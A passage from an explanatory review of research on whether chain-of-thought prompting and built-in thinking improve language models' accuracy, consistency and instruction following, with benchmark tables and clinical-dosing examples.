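| Manipulating symbols, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a network | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

The published comparisons used many different prompts and scoring methods, so the researchers also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets. The largest gains were again in mathematics, up to 66.9 points on GSM8K. Written steps made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

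One of the datasets, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The researchers divided its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. As much as 95% of the gain from written steps came from the group with an equals sign. The researchers found no feature that predicted when steps would help on the other questions.

StrategyQA and MuSR were exceptions. Results on StrategyQA, which asks questions that require combining several facts, improved significantly for 10 of the 14 models. Results on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries solved by weighing motive, means and opportunity, improved significantly for 6. Both datasets were designed to require several steps. Free-form writing improved only slightly when the model planned its response first, which matters for drafting clinical notes or reports.

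To find out why written steps help with mathematics and logic, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. For a word problem, the plan was a short Python program that set out the quantities and their relationships. The model either answered directly from the plan or worked through it in writing. In a third version, ordinary software ran the program. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain in accuracy. Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing, and the software was more accurate still in most settings. The researchers conclude that written steps are a "poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

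This supports the earlier advice to leave the dose calculation to code, since better tools often exist for the tasks on which written steps help most. These results give much less reason to expect written steps to help on tasks that have no such tool, such as judging whether a patient's complaint sounds urgent.

The study offers little evidence on long plans, such as scheduling a week of treatment, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The kind of comparison it collected also has a flaw. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did not prevent models from reasoning in writing when they were supposed to answer directly. When they told 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time, so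 such comparisons partly measure written steps against other written steps.

The measured gain from written steps can depend heavily on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested 36 models, and the most accurate gained 2.7 points when the baseline requested a direct answer but 16.0 when it forced one. Changing the baseline also reversed which model gained more in about a fifth of pairs. So some published gains are probably too small, and some rankings of models by their gains may be wrong. Sprague and colleagues checked in their own tests that direct answers came early in the output, so their baseline is unlikely to explain why they found so little benefit outside mathematics and logic.

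The same divide appears in models that reason without being asked. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a benchmark on which extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. It helped little with factual recall and simple queries, and sometimes made the answers worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on questions about what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models did better on one of three test sets, the ordinary models did better in every pairing on another, and results on the third were mixed. These comparisons are between different models, so differences in training could explain part of the result.

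### Better on average, less consistent

A model can become less reliable even when its average score does not fall. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model each question 25 times with the instruction "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly. This let them measure both a model's average score and how often it got the same question right every time.

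Five of the models had no built-in thinking. Step-by-step prompting raised their average scores by between 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini (too little to rule out chance) and 13.5 points for Gemini Flash 2.0. But the share of questions that a model got right all 25 times rose only in Claude Sonnet 3.5, by 10.1 points. It didn't change significantly in GPT-4o and fell in the other three, including by 17.2 points in Gemini Pro 1.5. The models got more of the hard questions right some of the time, but occasionally failed easy ones that they had reliably got right without the prompting.

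A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model that answers directly always gets 40 questions out of 100 right and always gets the other 60 wrong. With written steps, it gets each of the first 40 right 97% of the time and each of the other 60 right 25% of the time. Its average score rises from 40% to about 54%. But the chance of getting one of the first 40 right 25 times in a row is

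$$0.97^{25} \approx 0.47$$

so it now answers only about 19 questions perfectly, down from 40. One likely reason for the extra variation is that a direct answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so chance enters only once. A reasoned answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and an unlucky choice near the start can affect everything after it.

The three reasoning models benefited less from the instruction. It raised the average scores of o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 points and lowered that of Gemini Flash 2.5 by 3.3. The share of questions that Flash 2.5 answered correctly every time also fell by 13.1 points. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to respond, which added about 10 to 20 seconds. The ordinary models took 35% to 600% longer, although many of them already wrote some reasoning when the prompt neither asked for it nor ruled it out.

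In safety-sensitive work, occasional errors can be worse than lower average accuracy. If a model always gets a certain kind of dose wrong, a single test will reveal it, and the hospital can send those cases to a pharmacist. An error that occurs in 3% of runs is much harder to find. Ten test runs on the same case have only a 26% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance takes about 100 runs. A patient gets the result of one run. If that result is wrong, investigators who repeat the prompt will probably see the right answer and may not find out what happened.

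Voting across several runs can remove many occasional errors, but not constant ones. A deployer who can run the model several times per case may therefore reasonably accept more variation for a higher average accuracy, while one who runs it only once has more reason to avoid variation.

Asking for reasoning can raise accuracy without making answers less stable. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models problems from a graduate economics exam in five rounds, with and without a request for an explanation. Accuracy was 62.2% with the request and 55.2% without it. Answers were also slightly more consistent between rounds, scoring 0.878 with the request and 0.860 without it. However, a request to explain an answer isn't quite the same as an instruction to reason first, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer gets a perfect consistency score.

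### Tasks that written steps make worse

People sometimes do worse when they think a task through in words. For instance, psychologists have found that describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues gave AI models six tasks on which deliberation harms human performance. Models that reasoned first did much worse on three, and results on the others were mixed.

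The largest drop was 36.3 points, but it came from comparing o1-preview, a reasoning model, with GPT-4o, an ordinary one. The two models differ in more than whether they write steps, so the figure is weak evidence of how a prompt would affect either one. Liu and colleagues also caution that models and people don't think in exactly the same way. Still, the research on people gives a deployer some idea of where written steps might reduce accuracy, especially on tasks that people do well by quick recognition but struggle to put into words.

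Written steps can also lower accuracy on tasks that involve individual letters. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models with their built-in thinking on and off, on tasks such as deciding whether a string of letters is a palindrome. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 81.9% with thinking on and 89.9% with it off. Gemma4-31B, a model of similar size, did about equally well either way. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between o1-preview and GPT-4o because both settings use the same model.

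Even on a single task, the effect of written steps can depend on how developers trained the model. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) compared small base models that write computer code with instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow users' requests. They prompted for steps by adding one line, "Think step by step before implementing". The table shows how many of 164 Python problems the Qwen2.5-Coder models solved without and with that line.

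| Model size | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 9.8% → 23.2% | 64.6% → 49.4% |
| 7 billion | 17.7% → 34.1% | 84.1% → 83.5% |
| 14 billion | 15.9% → 44.5% | 84.1% → 86.6% |

At the smallest size, the line raised the base model's score by 13.4 points and lowered the instruction-tuned model's by 15.2. The loss was gone at 7 billion parameters, and the small gain at 14 billion could be chance. The line had almost no effect on two versions of another small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

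Part of the loss came from a 512-token limit on each response. With the extra line, the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model wrote 339 tokens on average instead of 227, and the share of responses that hit the limit before the code was complete rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of those responses failed. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that they account for about a third of the drop. The rest came from worse code in the responses that fit, where the success rate fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. They suspect that the explanations compete with the code, but can't confirm this without the developer's training data.

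Most large commercial models are unlikely to behave like a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But small models appeal to organisations that want to keep sensitive data on their own computers, and short output limits are a common way to save time and money. Anyone who asks such a system for steps should raise the limit and retest the model on the actual task.

### How consistent current models are

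Current models rarely fail simple tasks on a single attempt, so average scores do little to distinguish them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models succeed. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, each testing the same skill with small changes to names, order or layout. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, without tools, and used the results to estimate each model's chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all.

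The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. Their average score for getting all 16 right was 85.8%. Small differences on single tries turned into large ones: Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test. The leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% and 92.4%. If its failures had been spread evenly and independently, the second figure would have been

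$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

so its failures cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Voting could reduce the second kind of failure but would do nothing for the first.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of the slightly older models they tested had got wrong.

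Kelly and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work, including thinking, a model puts into a response. At low effort, almost every model could already answer at least one question in every family. Higher effort mainly made models succeed more consistently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 16 questions correctly in 35.3% of families at low effort and 67.6% at the highest. Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, but two other Gemini models showed no real change.

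In the Wharton tests, reasoning often made answers less consistent. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in their models, the difficulty of their questions, and whether a prompt or a setting produced the reasoning. But the newer results show that more reasoning can come with more consistency, at least in models trained to reason.

The type of task mattered here too. The table shows how often Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 right.

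| Type of task | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and step-by-step procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. If a model misreads the scale on a photographed syringe, further reasoning starts from the wrong number. A hospital that uses a model to read photographed labels or charts should not expect a higher effort setting to fix such mistakes.

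The models also made 132 slips in carrying out simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these slips, the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. For a dose prompt, a short program could catch this kind of mistake by comparing the number on the "FINAL:" line with the last result in the working.

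## Does prompting a model to reason first make it follow instructions better?

Two studies from 2025 found that models generally broke more constraints when prompted to reason first, even though reasoning gives them a chance to plan around those constraints. A 2026 study found gains in every model it tested, but its scoring raises doubts about how large those gains were, and perhaps about whether they were gains at all.

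### Fourteen models with and without a reasoning prompt

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test, in *When Thinking Fails*. They gave each model the same instructions twice, first alone and then with a prompt that told it to "carefully think step by step about the constraints and conditions", write its thinking after "THINK:" and put its answer after "ANSWER:". Because the prompt mentions the constraints, a bad result can't be blamed on a vague request to think.

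The researchers tested models ranging from open-weight ones with 1 billion parameters to commercial ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used two benchmarks, IFEval and ComplexBench. For IFEval, they used the lenient per-constraint score. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions and more than 5,300 scoring questions. In one item, the model must say what to eat in hot weather. The reply must be humorous, be between 50 and 100 characters long, and end with a traditional two-part saying followed by an emoticon.

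ComplexBench combines requirements in four ways, and a pharmacy's prompt could contain all of them:

- **And:** give the dose in millilitres, and use no more than forty words.
- **Chain:** list the patient's allergies, then calculate the dose.
- **Selection:** if the chart records an allergy to the drug, name it and stop; otherwise calculate the dose.
- **Nested:** any of these inside another.

Programs check some requirements and a language model judges the rest. A model that fails one requirement also fails every requirement that depends on it, so taking the wrong branch of a Selection can make it fail several at once.

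With the reasoning prompt, 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. The table gives the percentage of constraints that each of seven models met.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
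| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss on IFEval amounts to about three constraints out of 834. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points and Llama 3 8B lost 16, far more than chance would produce. These figures come from the first version of the paper. The version that Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS covers more than 20 models and reaches the same conclusion.

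### What went wrong in the answers

Li and colleagues read the responses to all 541 IFEval prompts and to more than 1,000 from ComplexBench, looking for cases where reasoning had changed whether the model met a constraint. Most of these cases fell into four patterns, two in which reasoning helped and two in which it hurt.

Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting the whole answer in quotation marks. It also helped with rules about words and characters that conflict with how a model usually writes. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with an exact phrase containing a phone number, and nothing after it. When it answered directly, it added a full stop and failed. When it reasoned first, it wrote that the phrase had to be the last text in the letter, and left out the full stop.

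Reasoning hurt instruction-following when the model planned its content carefully but neglected a simple limit, for example by writing too many words or using capitals in a text that had to be all lower case. It also hurt when the model added helpful content that nobody had asked for, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. Similarly, a model writing a dosing note could exceed a forty-word limit by being more thorough, or add an unrequested warning after the dose.

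The published examples of harm are less convincing than the patterns. In one, the model must repeat the request and then write a hotel advertisement without commas, but the sentence telling it to repeat the request contains a comma. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying just before that sentence and passed. With reasoning, it copied that sentence too and failed. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning distracted the model from a simple rule. But the two requirements conflict, and the failing answer was arguably the more complete copy.

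In another example, the model had to write a haiku in Italian without commas. After reasoning, it wrote a poem that met every constraint, but Li and colleagues count it as a failure because the reasoning contained commas, even though they write elsewhere that they scored only the answer. If the scoring program also checked the reasoning in other cases, part of the measured loss is an artefact, because reasoning in ordinary English will contain commas and capital letters. The paper doesn't give enough detail to show how much this matters. A deployer can have the same problem if software receives the reasoning along with the answer.

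### Did the models lose sight of the constraints?

To find out why reasoning hurt instruction following, Li and colleagues measured attention in two small models. Each layer of a transformer gives a weight to every token it draws on, and these attention weights add up to 1. The researchers had GPT-4o pick out the words in each prompt that stated a constraint, then measured how much weight those words received while the model wrote its answer, which they call constraint attention.

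Let $C$ be the set of tokens that state constraints, and let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ at step $t$. (Each layer has several attention heads that compute their own weights, and $a$ is the average over them.) Constraint attention at that layer and step is

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

Averaging this over all the tokens of the answer gives one number per layer, $\bar{\beta}^{(l)}$. The researchers then subtracted the value with reasoning from the value without it:

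$$\Delta\beta = \bar{\beta}_{\text{direct}} - \bar{\beta}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

In most cases, the models gave less weight to the constraints after reasoning. On average, the drop was larger for prompts where reasoning made compliance worse than for prompts where reasoning improved it, especially in the early and middle layers.

Some drop in constraint attention is almost inevitable, because attention weights must add up to 1 and reasoning adds more tokens to share them. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt and 100 tokens of its answer, each token would get a weight of 1/200. Adding 200 tokens of reasoning would reduce each weight to 1/400. Constraint attention would halve, even though the model would still treat the constraints like all the other text. The measure also ignores attention to any restatement of the constraints in the reasoning.

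This dilution doesn't easily explain why the drop was larger when reasoning did harm. If it were the full explanation, longer reasoning should have gone with worse compliance, but the correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect was weak in every model, between −0.18 and 0.23. So attention and failure may be linked, but the link needn't be causal, since a confusing prompt might both scatter the model's attention and lead it to break a rule. To show causation, researchers would have to increase the attention weights on the constraint tokens, change nothing else, and see whether compliance recovered. It is also uncertain whether a pattern in models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters holds in much larger ones.

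### Four repairs

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover what the reasoning prompt had cost. The table gives IFEval scores for five of the models.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | With worked examples | With self-reflection | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
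| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

The prompt included worked examples, four for IFEval and three for ComplexBench, which the researchers had made by correcting earlier failures by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet regained all it had lost, but the scores of all four Llama models fell sharply on IFEval, and Mixtral's fell from 56.4% to 32.0%. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because there were too few examples and they came from the outputs of particular models. That might explain why the examples would help only a little, but it hardly explains a loss of 33 points in a model with 70 billion parameters.

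The layout of the prompt may have contributed. The real instruction came before the solved examples, each of which had its own instruction, so a model could easily have answered the wrong one. But worked examples raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on ComplexBench by 6.6 points, so the layout can't be the whole explanation. A deployer shouldn't assume that adding examples will make a model follow a constraint it broke when reasoning, because examples can harm instruction following much more than the reasoning did.

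Self-reflection uses a second call, in which the model sees the instruction, its earlier reasoning and its draft answer. It states whether the draft meets every constraint and revises it if not. On IFEval this helped 11 of 14 models, and several scored higher than when they answered directly. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, reached 74.3%, up from 63.6%. It's unclear how much the original reasoning contributed, because the researchers didn't try self-reflection on answers written without it. The method made two of the smallest models worse, and on ComplexBench it lowered the scores of 10 of the 14. Checking whether a draft took the right branch of a nested instruction may be about as hard as the original task, unlike checking for commas, which is easy.

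In the third repair, the model reads the instruction and decides whether reasoning would help. Models chose to reason too often. Three of the Llama models scored exactly the same on IFEval as they had with the reasoning prompt, as expected if they always chose to reason. The method did better on ComplexBench, where every model scored higher than it had with the reasoning prompt.

The last repair uses a classifier to make that decision, a separate model that predicts from the instruction alone whether reasoning will raise the score. Li and colleagues trained one for each target model on half of the benchmark's prompts and tested it on the other half. This repair gave the most consistent improvement over the reasoning prompt, and they recommend it as the best of the four overall.

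A deployer, however, also needs to know how the classifier compares with asking for no reasoning at all. In the paper's IFEval results, answering directly beat the classifier for ten of 13 models. On ComplexBench the two were nearly level for most models. The comparison is rough because the classifier's scores come from only half of the prompts. The classifier seems to have helped mainly by switching off reasoning that shouldn't have been on. For a task that is only about form, leaving out the reasoning prompt is simpler.

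### A study that found gains

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested six large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on IFEval, ComplexBench and FollowBench. A reasoning prompt raised the share of constraints met by 3.6 to 4.9 points for every model on every benchmark. For GPT-4o, they also broke down the results by type of constraint.

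| Type of constraint | Direct | Reasoning prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 80.2% | 86.8% | 6.6 |
| Multi-step | 76.4% | 81.2% | 4.8 |
| Conflicting | 63.5% | 66.8% | 3.3 |
| Knowledge | 78.1% | 80.5% | 2.4 |
| Numerical | 72.5% | 74.1% | 1.6 |
| Format | 74.8% | 76.2% | 1.4 |

The order of the rows fits the results of other experiments. Reasoning helped most with logic and least with numerical limits and format, where Li and colleagues found many of their losses. The results differ on whether reasoning slightly improves or clearly worsens adherence to exact form.

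Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B on the same two benchmarks, so their figures can be set side by side.

| Model and benchmark | Li and colleagues: direct → reasoning | Zhao and colleagues: direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, IFEval | 90.6 → 90.2 | 79.5 → 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, IFEval | 85.6 → 77.3 | 75.1 → 79.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ComplexBench | 69.8 → 67.0 | 67.4 → 72.3 |
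| Llama 3.1 70B, ComplexBench | 66.8 → 60.2 | 63.4 → 67.8 |

On IFEval, the studies differ most in their direct-answer scores, which are more than 10 points lower in the newer study. Its direct score for GPT-4o, 78.9%, is even below the 83.57% that Zhou and colleagues measured in 2023 for the older GPT-4 under the strict rule. Lower direct scores leave more room for improvement, but they can't explain the results on ComplexBench, where the direct scores are similar and the effects are still opposite.

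The reasoning prompts may differ, but we can't tell how because Zhao and colleagues print only the prompts they used to extract and judge constraints. The number of runs also differs, since Zhao and colleagues averaged ten runs of each experiment, while Li and colleagues set their models to pick the most probable token each time. Averaging makes the newer figures less sensitive to chance, but chance would not explain a 12-point difference in the effect on Llama.

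Scoring is the more likely cause. Zhao and colleagues say they used short programs to check exact requirements such as word counts, and a different model from the one under test to judge the rest. In a sample of 1,000 constraints, this method agreed with human experts 96.2% of the time. But the IFEval figures don't fit that description. For GPT-4o answering directly, the paper reports that 78.9% of constraints were fully met, an average score of 82.5% with partial credit, and a task score of 80.3%, which depends on the worst-met constraint in each prompt. IFEval's own checks are all pass or fail, so partial credit would make no difference, and the task score couldn't be higher than the share of constraints met. The study must therefore have scored at least some requirements on a sliding scale, perhaps because it used GPT-4o to extract the constraints from each prompt instead of relying on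 IFEval's list.

In one of the paper's own illustrations, the stated word counts don't match the printed text. The instruction asks for an account of photosynthesis in exactly 100 words. The paper marks the ordinary response as too long and the response from the researchers' own method as exactly 100 words. As printed, the first has fewer than 100 words and the second fewer than 80, however one counts the symbols in the chemical equation. One bad illustration doesn't invalidate thousands of scores, but a program should get a word count right.

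In addition to automatic scoring, the study had three professional linguists rate 200 responses without knowing which method had produced them. With the reasoning prompt, the average rating for compliance with the constraints rose from 3.21 to 3.57 out of 5 for GPT-4o and from 3.35 to 3.69 for Claude. These ratings are a reason to take the gains seriously for requirements of content and style, but they are weaker evidence for strict format requirements. A linguist can give four out of five to a response with one stray sentence, even if that sentence makes the response unusable by software that requires a single number.

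### Reconciling constraints before the model answers

The reasoning prompt was only a point of comparison for Zhao and colleagues, whose main interest was in constraints that get in each other's way. Their method measures such conflicts first. It samples 11 responses to an instruction and estimates how much meeting constraint $i$ lowers the score $S_j$ on constraint $j$:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{E[S_j] - E[S_j \mid i \text{ is met}]}{E[S_j]}$$

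Suppose a model mentions every allergy in 80% of its draft notes, but in only 40% of those under forty words. Then $w_{ij}$ is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5. An algorithm uses these values to arrange the constraints in a tree with as little conflict as possible. Where a link in the tree still has a value above 0.3, a model writes an extra instruction, which the researchers call a bridge constraint, to reconcile the two constraints. For the allergy note, it might be "name each allergy in one word". The method also adds bridges between unrelated constraints, so that the model is less likely to overlook one of them. In the paper's example, a family trip to Tokyo must cover many sights with at most three activities a day, and the bridge tells the model to combine nearby attractions into one activity.

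With these additions, GPT-4o met 88.7% of constraints on IFEval, against 82.7% with the reasoning prompt. The difference was much larger on conflicting constraints, at 85.6% against 66.8%. The doubts about the scoring apply here too. The paper reports 24.5% extra computation, which presumably leaves out most of the computation needed to sample 11 responses. A person can still apply the idea by hand, without that computation, by adding an instruction on how to satisfy two rules that keep conflicting. Such an instruction is more specific than a request to think harder.

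### Shallow reasoning, and training a better kind

The second study from 2025, *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Qin et al.), supports Li and colleagues and offers a different explanation. The researchers tested seven small open-weight models on seven instruction-following benchmarks, including IFEval and ComplexBench. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to teach the models to reason about instructions. Three of the models already reasoned by default, so the researchers tried a reasoning prompt only on the other four. The table gives those four models' average scores across the seven benchmarks.

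| Model | Direct | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning in a separate call | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.6 | 38.8 | 45.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.6 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 54.5 | 65.2 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 8B | 68.6 | 57.5 | 64.1 | 68.7 |

The reasoning prompt lowered all four averages, by between 4 and 12 points. Qin and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as "superficial", with the models briefly paraphrasing the instruction, sometimes dropping a constraint, and then answering. On ComplexBench, Qwen2.5 7B wrote only about 80 tokens of reasoning on average. A model has to work through the steps of a hard mathematical problem to reach the answer, but it can produce a plausible haiku or dosing note immediately.

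Separating the reasoning from the answer undid much of the harm. In the third column, the model wrote its reasoning in one call, then received that reasoning and the original instruction in a second call that asked only for the answer. Part of the problem therefore seems to come from putting reasoning and answer in a single response. The averages still fell short of direct answering, and individual results varied. On IFEval, the two-call version raised Llama 3.1 8B from 77.6 to 80.2 but cut Qwen2.5 7B from 72.8 to 60.4.

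In training, the model wrote several responses to each instruction, each with reasoning. A response earned 2 points if it met every constraint and a fraction of a point if it met some, but lost 2 points if it met none. It also gained a point if the reasoning and the answer were in their proper places, and lost a point if they weren't. Programs checked exact constraints, and a language model judged those about meaning and style.

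To avoid rewarding reasoning that did nothing, the researchers also had the model write some responses to each instruction with the reasoning left blank. They skipped the instruction during training if the best response with reasoning scored lower than the worst one without it. This test is too lenient to support Qin and colleagues' claim that it guarantees a causal link between the reasoning they keep and better compliance. An instruction passes even if reasoning makes most responses worse, as long as one response with reasoning matches the worst response without it.

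Training raised the average of Qwen2.5 1.5B by nearly 12 points over direct answering, but barely changed the averages of Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. Among the three models that already reasoned by default, the two with 1.5 billion parameters also gained more (10.5 and 5.2 points) than the one with 7 billion (0.6 points). Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 67.0 to 4.1 after training. The gains also depended on the kind of instruction. These are the ComplexBench scores of Qwen2.5 7B, answering directly and after training.

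| How the instruction combines its requirements | Direct | After training |
|---|---|---|
| And | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Chain | 71.0 | 76.2 |
| Selection | 65.7 | 69.2 |
| Selection and Chain together | 62.7 | 63.0 |

Trained reasoning helped when the model had to work out what to do and in what order, but made little difference when the instruction was a flat list of requirements. On IFEval, which consists of such lists, the trained Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.1, less than the 72.8 it got by answering directly, though Ministral 8B rose from 59.5 to 72.6. In a hospital's prompt, reasoning is therefore more likely to help with "if the chart records an allergy, stop" than with "use no more than forty words".

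Training Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical problems alone raised its average score with a reasoning prompt from 68.3 to 72.1, almost back to the level of its direct answers. Training it on complex instructions alone lowered the average to 64.8, and training it on both gave the best results. The model apparently had to learn to reason at length in a subject where reasoning helps before it could apply the skill to instructions. Current reasoning models have had far more training of this kind, which may be one reason to expect more from them than from the models in these experiments.

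An earlier method, from *Thinking LLMs* (2024), also trains reasoning by its results and needs no examples of good thinking. It prompts an ordinary chat model to write a thought followed by a response, and samples several such pairs for each instruction. It then compares only the responses and trains the model to prefer the thoughts that led to better ones. The main difference is that this method judges responses by overall quality, while Qin and colleagues count the constraints met. A deployer who can only write prompts cannot use either method. Because both methods judge only the response, they can also reward a thought that misstates a rule if a good response follows.

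## Which kinds of instruction gain and which lose when built-in thinking is switched on?

To test a reasoning prompt, researchers have to add words to the prompt, and those words can affect a model in other ways, for example by reminding it of the constraints. Some reasoning models avoid this problem because they let researchers switch built-in thinking on and off. Researchers can then compare the two settings without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the wording of the task.

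### What the switch isolates

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is a weaker test. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models built from them. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct met every constraint in 81.0% of prompts, while s1-32B, a reasoning model built from it, did so in 58.0%. The extra training itself may account for some of that 23-point gap.

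Differences between models can also be much larger than the effect of switching thinking on. In *The Instruction Gap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash violated its instructions 1,202 times with thinking off and 1,094 times with it on, a reduction of 9%. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had 731 violations, fewer than the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro (756) and DeepSeek-R1 (1,061).

Switching thinking off removes the separate reasoning trace, but the model may still reason in its answer, so a deployer who wants short, clean output may not get it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on hard competition problems, Qwen3-8B wrote 4,062 tokens on average with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found visible reasoning in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions with thinking off. When they told five models to give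 only the answer, the share of open-ended responses that complied rose from almost none to about 40%, but accuracy fell by about 15 points.

### Small average changes, many reversals

Senthil Kumar used the switch on five of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. To turn thinking off, the software puts an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply, and the model goes straight to its answer. The models always chose the most probable next token, a method called greedy decoding. The scoring program received only the final answer, so commas in the trace could not count against it. (Whether the trace itself follows instructions is a separate matter, which *ReasonIF* (2026) tests.)

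All five models scored slightly lower on IFEval with thinking on. The table gives the share of prompts whose result changed.

| Model | Failed without thinking, passed with it | Passed without thinking, failed with it | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 11.8% | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.5% | 7.9% | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.2% | 6.5% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.8% | 5.4% | −0.6 |
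| Qwen3-32B | 4.6% | 6.8% | −2.2 |

For Qwen3-32B, thinking fixed about 25 of the 541 prompts and broke about 37, or 9% of those that had worked. The net loss was only about 12 prompts, but about 62 gave a different result. A hospital that had tested all its prompts with thinking off would need to test them again after switching it on.

Thinking may not have caused all of these reversals. Dong and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can change whether a model passes. Senthil Kumar doesn't report how many results would flip after a trivial change to the input, so the flip rates of 10% to 20% probably overstate the effect of thinking.

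### Planning and Precision

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups to find out which gained and which lost with thinking on. The nine Precision types consistently did worse. They depend on exact local form, so a single wrong character can break them. The five Planning types, which require the model to count something or coordinate parts of the whole answer, mostly did better or held steady. The other eleven types, called Neutral, showed no stable pattern.

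| Group | Example constraints | Change in Qwen3, in points | Change in four Hunyuan models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | At least 300 words; the letter "i" fewer than six times; a minimum number of highlighted sections | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | No commas; all lower case; an exact closing phrase; the whole answer in quotation marks | −8.5 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Neutral | Valid JSON; forbidden words; a set number of bullet points | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

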